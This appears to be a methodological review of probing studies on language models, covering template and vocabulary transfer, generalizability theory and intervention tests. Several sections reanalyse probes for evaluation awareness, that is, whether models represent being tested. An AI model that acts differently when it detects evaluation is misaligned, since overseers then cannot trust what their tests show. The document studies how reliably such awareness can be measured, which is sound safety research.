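| New at test time | Strongest claim that success supports | A cue that can still leak through |
|---|---|---|
| Item: a new combination of familiar words in a familiar template | The probe hasn't just memorised whole prompts | Paris is usually a birthplace in this dataset |
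| Vocabulary: names and cities absent from training | The probe doesn't need particular names or cities | The birthplace always comes first |
| Sentence template | The code recurs across the wordings tested | Every template contains the word "born" |
| Discourse pattern | The code doesn't depend on one selection and order of facts | "Born in" always has the same relation index |
| Task, such as answering questions instead of completing sentences | The code is common to the tasks tested | Both tasks mention the birthplace last |

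A test lower in the table isn't always harder, because a new pattern can reuse every word and sentence from training. Dai and colleagues, for example, applied grid projections to new patterns but kept the wording the same. Similarly, Devbunova trained an evaluation-awareness probe on all four combinations of format and context, then tested it on prompts from the same four sources, so only the items were new.

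### New words

Even a test on new words is easy to get wrong when a dataset puts the same words into several templates. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used 85 objects, such as a banana, in eight templates that ask for the object's colour, giving 680 prompts. If we assign 80% of them to training at random, the chance that a test prompt's object never appears in training is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. A probe could then memorise each object's colour.

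Nadaf avoided this by splitting the data by object instead of by prompt, so the probes were tested only on new objects. They still scored 82% to 88% across six models, with a prediction counted as correct if the right word was among the probe's top ten. But control probes trained on shuffled colours scored 88% to 99%. The dataset has few colours, so a probe that always lists the ten most common ones will usually include the right answer, even for new objects.

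A related problem arose before large language models existed. In 2015, many researchers were training classifiers to judge from word vectors whether one word names a category that includes another, as "animal" includes "cat". Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) examined such classifiers on five datasets in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* If "animal" is the second word in many positive training pairs, a classifier can learn to accept any pair that ends in "animal", which they called lexical memorisation.

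They also divided the vocabulary so that no word appeared in both training and test data. The classifiers could no longer memorise "animal", but they could still learn what typical category words have in common and accept "vehicle" on that basis. This showed in mismatched pairs such as "banana" and "animal", which the classifiers accepted almost as readily as correct pairs.

Suppose a classifier takes this shortcut, using only the second word and accepting 90% of category words and 10% of other words. If the negative test pairs end in other words, its accuracy is 90%. If they are mismatched pairs that end in category words, it wrongly accepts 90% of them, and its accuracy falls to (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%. All the words can be new in both tests, so the drop comes from the choice of negative examples.

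Probes for grammar try to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other, but meaning can help them guess, since "dog" is a likely subject of "barked". In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on sentences with invented content words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Both probes did worse on the invented words with all three models tested: BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One of them recovered 15.4 percentage points fewer of the links between words on average. For BERT, one probe's lead over the baselines shrank by 53%.

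The remaining lead is better evidence of grammatical information than the original score. But the drop may overstate how much the probes relied on meaning, because the language model itself may analyse sentences less well when they contain unfamiliar, invented words.

A cue can survive a change of vocabulary. In *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, Shu (2026) gave three small models texts such as "In the story, Ann wears red. Bob wears blue. Now Ann wears" and measured how activations differ between texts in which the two people wear the same colour and texts in which they wear different colours. A single direction fitted to 128 groups of names accounted for 80% to 89% of the squared length of this difference in 64 groups with new names.

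The templates and colours were reused with new names, and a text repeats a word when two people wear the same colour. Shu tested how much this repetition mattered with texts that first define a code, in which "crimson" and "cherry" both mean red. Two people can then match through one repeated word or two different words. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the match accounted for 48% of the colour-related variation when the word was repeated and 6% when the words differed. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 56% and 8%.

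A direction fitted to texts with repeated colours separated matches from mismatches among different words with 64% accuracy in Llama and 58% in Qwen, but only 50% in GPT-2 Small. Much of the signal that transferred to new names therefore probably reflected repetition, with a weaker signal for category in Llama and Qwen.

### New templates

Nadaf's main experiment tested transfer between templates on a larger scale, using function vectors instead of probes. A model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, up:" can infer the task from the examples and answer "down". A function vector points from the mean last-token activation on prompts without such examples to the mean on prompts with them. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activation on a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

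A pilot study had used three tasks on one model, with the same template wording for different tasks. Similarities between tasks could therefore have come from their shared wording. For the larger study, Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks and used no template for more than one task. Each task had two templates in each of four styles, which for antonyms include:

- natural: "The opposite of {X} is"
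- symbolic: "antonym({X}) ="
- question: "What is the antonym of {X}?"
- formal: "Antonym relation: {X} maps to"

A vector from each template can be tested on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task in each model, or 4,032 across the 12 tasks and six models.

Nadaf reports detailed results for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on the nine tasks where vectors worked at all. Averaged over those tasks, accuracy was 61% when the vector came from the same template and 56% when it came from another. Accuracy dropped most in English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%, while three tasks did slightly better with vectors from other templates. Accuracy averaged 42% between templates of the same style and 44% between templates of different styles, so style made almost no difference. These figures use the layer and vector strength that gave the best accuracy, which somewhat inflates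 both sides of the comparison.

The results also show that transfer has to be tested directly, because it can't be reliably inferred from how similar two templates' vectors are. In the pilot, the correlation between similarity and transfer was −0.572, meaning more similar vectors transferred worse, largely because two of the three tasks hardly worked at all. In the larger study, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 depending on the model. After accounting for the task, similarity raised the explained variance in transfer by at most 1.1 percentage points.

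To keep the tasks apart, Nadaf put a task-specific keyword in every template. All eight antonym templates contain "antonym" or "opposite", and all eight plural templates contain "plural" or "pluralize". The wording therefore identifies the task completely, providing log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of information if the tasks are equally common. A probe trained to predict the task from seven templates could succeed on the eighth just by detecting the keyword.

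The keywords complicate the steering results too. "The opposite of hot is" already specifies the task, so a vector might help just by making the model give a short answer immediately. The models' accuracy without examples or a vector correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes from this that the vectors redirect abilities the models already have. All 4,032 pairs keep the task the same, so they don't show how much of the effect is specific to that task. Adding the plural vector to an antonym prompt would be a useful control.

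The pilot's shared wording was the better choice for a probe that predicts the task. If every task uses "Input: hot. Output:" and only the examples before it differ, the probe can't identify the task from the template. Researchers could write several such neutral templates, use each for every task, and hold some out for testing.

In an informal experiment posted online, the distinction between abstract and concrete words partly survived a change of template. The experimenter first compared ten abstract words with ten concrete ones in Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, using a different template for each group. Abstract words came after "A nuance of the debate over" and concrete ones after "One of the components of". The experimenter used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features, and measured overlap as the share of all active features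 that were active in both groups.

| Text given to the model | Overlap between abstract and concrete words |
|---|---|
| A separate template for each group | 6% |
| Four neutral templates used for both groups | 17% to 24% |
| The word alone | 15% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 33% |

The original templates clearly exaggerated the separation. The neutral templates may understate it, since both groups share words such as "Tell me about", which activate the same features. Using the word alone avoids both problems and gives a figure of 15%, well below the 28% to 29% the experimenter found for weaker distinctions, such as animate and inanimate. The Wikipedia figure isn't lower than the figures for those weaker distinctions, though the method was slightly different.

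The features favouring concrete words were also more stable. In at least four of the five templates, 57 features favoured concrete words and only 18 favoured abstract words. About 30% of these stable features seemed to reflect accidents of the word list. One responded to the letter "m", which occurs in several of the concrete words. Varying the template can't remove a cue in the words, so a study has to vary the words too.

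### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table has a row for each training set and a column for each test set. We can use the first section's two-feature model of birthplaces and word order to predict the patterns in the table. The datasets differ only in how often the birthplace comes first.

| Trained on | Tested on: always first | Tested on: first in half | Tested on: always second |
|---|---|---|---|
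| Birthplace always first | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| First in 75% | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| First in half | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Always second | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Transfer between "always first" and "first in half" is asymmetric. A probe trained on "always first" falls to 50% on the mixed data, while a probe trained on the mixed data scores 84% on both datasets. The second result shows that the model has a code common to both word orders, and that the narrower dataset led the first probe to a different feature. If we had run only the first test, we might have concluded that the model has no such code.

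If we remove the birthplace concept from the model, the "always first" and "always second" rows stay exactly the same, so we can't use them to judge whether the model has the concept. Every score in the "first in half" row falls from 84% to 50%. The "first in 75%" row becomes 100%, 50% and 0%, so the 63% in the table is also evidence of the concept, even though it is the lowest score in its row.

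Like the lie detectors that scored below chance, the probes that scored 0% rely on a feature that predicts the label in reverse, in this case word order.

Test sets in real studies also differ in difficulty, so it is safer to compare scores within a column than within a row. A score of 70% on a new template is poor if a probe trained on that template reaches 95%, but good if that probe reaches only 72%. Even this comparison can understate transfer, because a probe trained on the new template can use that template's own cues. In the "always first" column, for example, the probe that scores 84% is better than the one at the top that scores 100%.

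### Why failed transfer is ambiguous

When transfer between two templates fails both ways, the model may have no common code for them, or it may have one that the context shifts. Such a shift can put nearly every score on one side of the threshold, as in the first section's AUROC example, even though the probe's direction still separates the two groups as well as before.

A few further tests can distinguish the possibilities. In the table, we assume the same noise as before, so a probe that has found the concept scores 84%. We also assume that the labels are equally common and that word order doesn't predict the label in the new template or across the several other templates in the last column. For the shifted code, the average scores in the old template are −1 for workplaces and +1 for birthplaces, and the new template adds 3 to both. "Recentred" means we subtract each template's average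 activation before applying the probe.

| Situation in the new template | Old probe | Old probe, recentred | Probe trained on the new template | Probe trained on several other templates, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, shifted | 51% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Same code, but the old probe had learned a cue | 50% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| A code in an unrelated direction | 50% | 50% | 84% | 50% |
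| No linearly readable code | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The old probe's score is nearly the same in all four situations. Recentring identifies the shift, but only the last column distinguishes a common code that the old probe missed from one that differs between templates. This works only if the new template stays out of training, because with thousands of dimensions, a probe trained on two templates can combine two unrelated codes and do well on both.

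Recentring also depends on the mix of labels. If 90% of the cities in the new template are birthplaces, the average score is close to the birthplace scores, and subtracting it puts many birthplaces on the wrong side of the threshold. In this example, accuracy would be 62% instead of 84%.

Shu's experiments include a likely case of a shifted code. Shu estimated a model's input from its later activations, then applied a linear readout to those estimates to identify which colour each of two people had. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy was 50.8% for both people, close to chance. Each text belonged to a group of four that covered every combination of the two colours. When Shu subtracted the group's average score from each text's score, without changing the readout's weights, accuracy rose to 68.0% and 66.4%.

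If the scores had been noise, subtracting an average would have left accuracy near 50%, so the readout must have contained some colour information, hidden by differences between groups. As with Merin's minimal pairs, the correction requires every version of the text, so it can't be used to classify a new prompt on its own.

The sign of a common direction's effect in one template may also not predict its sign in another. Shu added one fixed vector to the activations of Qwen2.5 1.5B in prompts that stated colours directly and in prompts that used the colour code. The vector raised the model's preference for the queried person's colour by 0.0030 logits in the direct prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 in the coded ones. This is weak evidence of a meaningful reversal, because random vectors of the same length had larger effects, 0.0104 and 0.0035.

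### Crossing several kinds of novelty

If a test changes the template, the vocabulary and the position of the facts all at once, a failure can't be traced to any one change. But a probe that relies on two cues can pass every test when each test changes only one thing. The grid study's tests did not rule out such a probe.

Shu's confirmation design addresses both problems. It uses another set of texts, with 12 templates and four layouts that place the facts at different positions.

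| Purpose | Templates | Layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0–5 | 0 and 1 |
| Choosing settings | 6–7 | 2 |
| New conditions for confirmation | 8–11 | 3 |

The confirmation texts vary in template, position and vocabulary. Each of these properties can be familiar or new, and the texts cover all eight combinations. Comparing two combinations that differ in only one property measures the effect of that property. Repeating the comparison with another property also new shows whether the effect grows. Using separate templates to choose settings keeps the final test templates new.

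The new templates may not differ much from the others. Shu describes a common sentence skeleton with 12 relation words for the grammar texts and 12 predicate words for the texts about colours. Since there are also 12 templates, they probably differ mainly in one word. If so, success on templates 8 to 11 would show that a readout works with a new verb, but not whether it works with a new sentence structure.

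Shu's paper reports the results by layout and leaves the breakdown into eight cells to the accompanying data. The layout results already show how much position can matter. In GPT-2 Small, Shu compared a readout trained on the old layouts with one retrained for the new layout, using cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the readout gives to the correct label. Retraining lowered cross-entropy by 1.26. Since cross-entropy can't be negative, the old readout's value on the new layout must have been at least 1.26. It did worse than always answering "50%", which would give 0.69, because it was often confident and wrong.

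A larger comparison covered all three models, with 12 cases each. The readouts added a correction, based on the activations of four tokens near the end of the text, to one token's activation. Shu compared corrections trained on the old layouts with corrections retrained on the new one, and tested both in two layouts, P0 and P1. In the texts about colours, the colours were the third and ninth tokens in P0, and the eighth and twelfth in P1. Retraining gave a clear improvement in 30 of 36 cases in P0. In P1, it made the average result worse in all 36 cases, clearly in 35. We would expect this if P0 is the new layout and P1 a familiar one.

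The corrections therefore worked best on the layout they were trained for, even though the four tokens had the same roles and order in both layouts. In one case in Llama 3.2 1B, the best single token identified a colour with 72.2% accuracy in either layout. Adding the other tokens lowered accuracy to 66.2% in P0 and raised it to 76.6% in P1. Researchers who tested only P1 would have concluded that combining tokens helps.

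These results don't show which aspect of the layout matters. As Shu notes, the two layouts differ in the surrounding words, the position of the facts and the distance between them. Shu suggests separately varying the spacing, the amount of text before the facts and their absolute position, while keeping the facts the same.

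## How many prompts a claim about a model needs

Shu's results changed with the layout of the texts, and another layout might have changed them again, so testing a probe on one or two new templates may not be enough. The number needed depends on how much results vary from one prompt to the next. Psychologists faced the same problem with lists of words.

### Word lists as samples

In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised the common practice of generalising from a sample of words without accounting for variation between words. Suppose a researcher measures how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and that reading times for individual words have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. The difference between the two lists' averages then has a standard deviation of 50 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 16 milliseconds, even if people read nouns and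 verbs equally fast in general. Testing more people gives a more precise measurement of the difference between these two lists but doesn't reduce the 16 milliseconds, so with enough people, a difference that is due only to the choice of words becomes statistically significant.

Clark argued that researchers should treat words as a sample from a larger population, just as they treat people. Forster and Dickinson ran simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allowed for sampling variation in only words or only people could give false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

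Schuurman (2011) summarises a later reply that researchers rarely choose words at random, and that matching their lists carefully removes much of the accidental difference between them. A probing study can match its task texts perfectly by using the same ones in both conditions, but the wording around the tasks has to differ, so matching can't remove the effect of that wording.

### One probe with 36 pairs of framings

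In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much that wording matters for probes of evaluation awareness. Six framings described the model's situation as a test, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six described it as ordinary use, such as a private chat. Every framing contained the same task texts, whereas the two-by-two study of format compared differently formatted tasks.

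Crossing the framings gives 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël calculated the difference-of-means direction from the deployment framing to the evaluation framing, then tested how well it separated test prompts from deployment prompts in a set of 400 from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across layers, so 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation. Other researchers have compared this score across models to find out whether larger ones are more aware of tests.

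The table gives the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs, all with the monitored trial as the evaluation framing. The last column is the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
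| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have reported either trend.

With only four models, however, this range is less striking than it looks. If the scores were normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 independent ones would typically span about −0.95 to +0.95. Noël gets better evidence by splitting the scoring prompts in half and calculating each pair's trend on both halves. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to 2 × 0.776/1.776 = 0.874 for the full set of prompts. For these four models, then, the trend depends reliably on the framings and not just on which prompts were in the test set. This doesn't show that four other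 models would follow the same trends.

In tests on ten models from four families, the directions themselves also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions built with the same framings from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built with different pairs of framings averaged 0.3749. Using only the last token's activation, which reduces the influence of the framing's own words, gave similar values of 0.9835 and 0.3520.

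Even 0.3749 overstates how similar the directions from independently written prompts would be, because many of the 36 pairs share a framing. Noël attributes 27.3% of the directions' variance to a part they all share, 39.9% to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine similarity of about 0.67 for two directions with the same evaluation framing, 0.59 for two with the same deployment framing and 0.27 for two that share neither.

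The common part may still reflect something about evaluation in general. It is unlikely to come only from words such as "graded", since the three deployment framings in the table also mention grading or review to deny it.

### Dividing the variation into components

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, measures how much a result depends on each choice behind it. We can illustrate the idea with the 7B model's score in the first row of the table:

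0.217 = 0.188 − 0.010 + 0.000 + 0.039

The average of all twelve scores is 0.188. The 7B model's average is 0.010 lower, and the average for this pair of framings is close to the overall average. The remaining 0.039 is the interaction, the part specific to this model with this pair. In the second row, the same model's interaction is −0.036. Interactions like these change the order of the models from row to row.

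A variance component measures how much one of these parts varies, after we subtract the variation that the other parts would produce by chance. Noël divided the items into four blocks to estimate the effect of items as well. The components appear in a chart, but the numbers printed in the paper imply approximately these shares:

| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Model: differences that recur across framings and items | 0.8% |
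| Model × framing: framings change the differences between models | 36.5% |
| Model × items: items change the differences between models | 2.7% |
| Residual: everything else that changes those differences | 26% |
| Effects that raise or lower every model's score equally | 34% |

The reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would recur with new framings and items. With k pairs of framings and n blocks of items, it is

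Eρ²(k,n) = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × framing)/k + σ²(model × items)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn)]

Averaging over k pairs divides their interaction with the model by k, just as the average of several dice rolls varies less than a single roll. The last row of the table doesn't enter the formula because equal changes leave the comparison between models unaffected. For one pair and four blocks,

Eρ² = 0.8 / (0.8 + 36.5 + 2.7/4 + 26/4) = 0.8/44.5 = 0.018

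The coefficient would be 1 for a perfectly reliable measurement. With unlimited items, the last two terms disappear but the 36.5 remains, so the coefficient rises only to 0.8/37.3 = 0.021. With unlimited framings and the same four blocks, it rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 2.7/4) = 0.54.

Ranking the models, which requires no fitted components, suggests the same conclusion. Kendall's W, which is 1 when every pair ranks the models identically, was 0.066. The median W was 0.740 in simulated designs of the same shape with real differences between models.

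### The same scores can support a narrower claim

The coefficient is so low because the claim covers framings in general. Suppose a researcher wants only to compare the four models' scores for one particular pair. The interaction with that pair is then part of what they are measuring, so it moves to the top of the fraction:

(0.8 + 36.5)/44.5 = 0.84

The scores therefore reliably measure how these models respond to, say, a monitored trial and a private chat, and are unreliable only as measures of evaluation awareness.

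*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same effect in essay marking. Agreement between raters tends to look high because the calculation holds the essay question fixed, although most researchers want to generalise to other questions. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which language models rate learners' writing. Repeated runs with one prompt and one model agreed at 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error.

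Prompts don't always matter much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies across several language models and found that prompts, including their interactions with models, accounted for little of the variance. Researchers have to measure how much of the variance is due to prompts in their own task.

### Where the figure of nine comes from

By convention, a reliability of 0.80 is enough for comparisons. To reach it, the error terms in the formula must total no more than a quarter of the variance between models, or 0.2 in the table's units. With four blocks, the interaction with items alone contributes 0.7, so adding framings can't bring the total down to 0.2. Even with seven times as many items, we would need more than 350 pairs.

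Noël's estimate of about nine is optimistic for these models because it assumes much larger differences between them than Noël found. It takes those differences from Manek (2026), *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, where the same four models' scores span 0.102. Averaged over Noël's 36 pairs, their scores span only 0.023. Manek used a single set of contrasting prompts, so the wider span includes the models' interactions with those prompts, which is the error that more framings should remove.

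The formula also treats the 36 pairs as independent, but they contain only six evaluation framings. If a model responds unusually to one framing, all six pairs that include it will show the effect. Averaging over the full design therefore divides that interaction by 6, not 36. When Noël accounted for the crossing, the reliability of the full design fell from 0.629 to 0.257 and the requirement rose to 56 evaluation framings. The 0.629 must come from a somewhat different calculation, since it exceeds the 0.54 that the formula allows for unlimited framings, but the design still requires a correction.

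Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families.

| | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Correlation of score with size | −0.988 to +0.939 | −0.622 to +0.999 | −0.843 to +0.995 |
| Pairs with a positive correlation | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| Variance due to the model | 0.8% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Reliability, one pair and one block | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.263 |
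| Model × framing divided by model × items | 13.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 |

For OLMo-2, the formula gives ten framings without any assumption about the differences between models. But four models give only three degrees of freedom, so for normally distributed data, a 95% interval for the variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. Four models are therefore too few to determine whether a new family would need five framings or fifty. The evidence that one isn't enough is stronger, since no family came close to 0.80 with a single pair.

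The families also differ on the original question. Larger OLMo-2 models scored higher for five pairs in six, so it is reasonable to say that scores in that family rise with size, although testing only one arbitrary pair could still have given the opposite result.

### What a meaningless direction scores

More framings won't help if the test prompts are a poor measure of the concept. In the Situational Awareness Dataset, the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier given only word counts separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for one class and "write" for the other. Prompt length alone gave 0.595.

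When classes differ this much, even a random direction separates them a little. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' average activations and tr(Σ) the variance within the classes, added up over all dimensions. The squared distance between the classes along a random direction, relative to the variance along it, is then on average about

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

Noël calculates that this should give an AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed average was 0.599. The published score is the highest across 24 to 36 layers and counts separation in either direction, which raises it further.

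To find out how high a meaningless direction could score, Noël adapted the idea of a control task to Manek's probe. That probe's direction is the average difference between activations for two answers to the same question, over about 200 questions. The control gives each difference a random sign:

d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

This keeps the questions, the model and the scoring method but removes any consistent link to evaluation. For the four Qwen2.5 models, the control directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values on average. The published score for the 7B model was 0.190, below the control averages of 0.220 and 0.203 for two prompt formats. One model scored two standard deviations above its control when the instruction was in the system prompt, and two different models did so when it was in the user's message.

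Most of these scores are too close to the control to be evidence that the models represent evaluation, though the models may still do so. The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. When Noël included directions for harmful requests, only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept clearly exceeded their controls. Word counts also separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.993.

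### Choices that published methods leave open

Researchers who follow a published description still have to decide which layers to include, whether to drop the start token and blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description, and added them to the design. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Reliability was 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 when the calculation allowed for other versions. During Noël's project, a change in line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result.

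Large effects of this kind are easy to overlook because each choice looks like a technical detail. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS 20B with three chat templates, the markers that separate a conversation's turns. The default template gave a much higher AUROC than the other two. They suggest this is because the developers had optimised that template. That is plausible, but the score still depended on something other than the model's size.

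### The published trends, reanalysed

Chaudhary and colleagues tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that evaluation awareness increases predictably with size. Manek tested 11 and found no such pattern. Among the Qwen2.5 models, AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5B to 0.792 at 3B, fell to 0.690 at 7B and partly recovered in larger models. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B.

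Noël attributes the disagreement to the prompts, because both published correlations lie within the range of the 36 pairs. Prompts could explain the disagreement, but this is weak evidence that they do, because that range includes almost every possible correlation. The two studies also tested different models.

The positive trend survived the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer favors models with more layers, which tend to be larger. Subtracting an estimate of this advantage reduced the correlation between score and size only from +0.600 to +0.561. The random-sign control would be a stricter test, but it would require running all 15 models again. Nobody has repeated the study with other framings. Noël also found two released score files in which the layer and item axes appeared to be swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which order is correct. *Evaluation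 Awareness in Language Models* uses the result as a reason to think that evaluation awareness is unlikely to recede. The result still stands, but it is not yet strong enough to support that conclusion.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores didn't rise with model size, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. Such contamination should raise a model's score whichever framings the researcher uses. The smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones in exactly half of Noël's 36 pairs. We therefore can't tell from the original pattern whether contamination or the choice of prompts caused it.

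Manek also reported that the best layer for the probe moves from late in small models to early in large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the 3B model and 2% of the way through the 14B model. Noël found that resampling the items moved the best layer across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in one. Manek's shift is larger, but if the curve has two nearly equal peaks, one early and one late, the best layer could simply have switched between them. Reporting how often each layer is best under resampling would show whether this happened.

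### Which prompts and which models a claim covers

Researchers can't sample from all possible evaluation prompts because nobody has a list of them. Noël designed the framings to differ from one another, which may have made the interaction larger than it would be for the prompts researchers usually write. Noël replies that existing methods place no limit on the choice of framing. That is a fair criticism of the methods, but the 36.5% still describes only the framings Noël chose.

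Kishore recommends deciding in advance which prompts count as equivalent. A paraphrase that changes what the prompt measures is not equivalent, while paraphrases that are almost identical hide the error that a study should reveal. By this standard, some of Noël's framings may measure different things. A benchmark and a monitored trial are different kinds of evaluation, and a model could represent each accurately without using the same direction for both. We would need several paraphrases of each framing to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the situation described. If results agreed across paraphrases but not across situations, probes could still measure awareness of particular kinds of test.

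Studies also sample models, and Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers rarely say which population those models represent. The available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. The choice of models can matter a great deal. In Noël's data, adding three SmolLM2 models to seven models from three other families raised the reliability of comparing families with one pair of framings from 0.00002 to 0.640. Noël rejects the higher figure because the SmolLM2 models all have fewer than two billion parameters, so their family also differs from the others in size.

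Trott also asks in what respect a finding should carry over from one model to another. Components of two models might perform the same function, develop at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, connect to other components in the same way or have similar weights. Trott examined attention heads that focus on the previous token in four small Pythia models, using nine copies of each model trained from different random starting weights. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, roughly 1,000 steps in, but not always in the same layer. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. This is a reason to be cautious about claims, such as Manek's, that depend on comparing layers between models.

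Predictions about future models are harder to justify than claims about new prompts. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott discusses a problem described by the philosopher Daniel Steel. To apply a result from rats to humans, we need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but learning this may require the knowledge of humans that we lack. Researchers can escape this circle for prompts by writing new ones and testing them, but they can't test models that don't exist yet. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless present their trend as a way to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

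Steel proposes comparing the stages of a process where important differences are most likely to arise. For evaluation awareness, researchers could run the same crossed set of framings on each new model and check whether the same framings raise and lower its score. A trend that held across framings over several successive model generations would support a forecast much better than one measured with a single set of prompts.

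## Whether changing activations settles the question

Testing a probe on more prompts makes its result more general, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe decodes. If models did use it, we might expect those with better probe scores to perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other, and compared the scores with accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which a model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Scores from the most predictive kind of probe explained only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

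They also checked, for individual sentences from four difficult BLiMP sets, whether the probe had found the link between words that the choice depends on. In three of the sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models. If their results were unrelated and either one was right half the time, they would match in 50% of cases.

This doesn't mean that the models ignore the decoded structure. All 32 could use it and still differ in accuracy for other reasons. Agarwal and colleagues ran no interventions, which test use more directly. The usual argument from a successful intervention has two premises:

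1. If changing the activations along a decoded direction changes the output as expected, the model uses the decoded structure.
2. If the model uses the structure, it belongs to the model and not to the dataset.

Researchers also reason in reverse, from an unchanged output to the conclusion that the model doesn't use the structure. All three inferences can fail.

### Patching, steering and removal

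Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". If we copy an activation from the first run into the second and the model then answers "Paris", the activation carried information that can determine the answer. We can copy the whole activation or only its component along a direction v of length 1. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and removal subtracts the activation's component along it. With h for the current activation and h′ for the one from the other run, the results are:

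whole patch: h′  
patch along v: h + (v·h′ − v·h)v  
steering: h + αv  
removal: h − (v·h)v

If h = (1, 4), h′ = (5, 2) and v = (1, 0), a whole patch gives (5, 2) and a patch along v gives (5, 4). Steering with α = 2 gives (3, 4), and removal gives (0, 4).

Any of these changes can alter the output just by disrupting the model, so researchers need to compare them with changes along other directions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering along the probe's direction reversed more of a model's yes-or-no answers than steering along orthogonal directions, which reversed up to about half, as guessing would. But in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a single probe direction did no better than random ones across 11,556 generated texts.

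A failure like this may be the probe's fault. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama 2 7B's activations at their names. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the label / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. A component with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10 without a penalty, but only 0.01 if λ/n is 0.1. A component with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets 0.50 and 0.45. Without a penalty, the probe therefore points mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

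Emneby and colleagues patched the activation at one person's name along the probe's direction, using another person's activation. They then measured how far the predicted decade was from the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no patch, and 7.1 with a penalised one. Both probes decoded the birth year, so testing only the first would have wrongly suggested that the model doesn't use a linear code for it.

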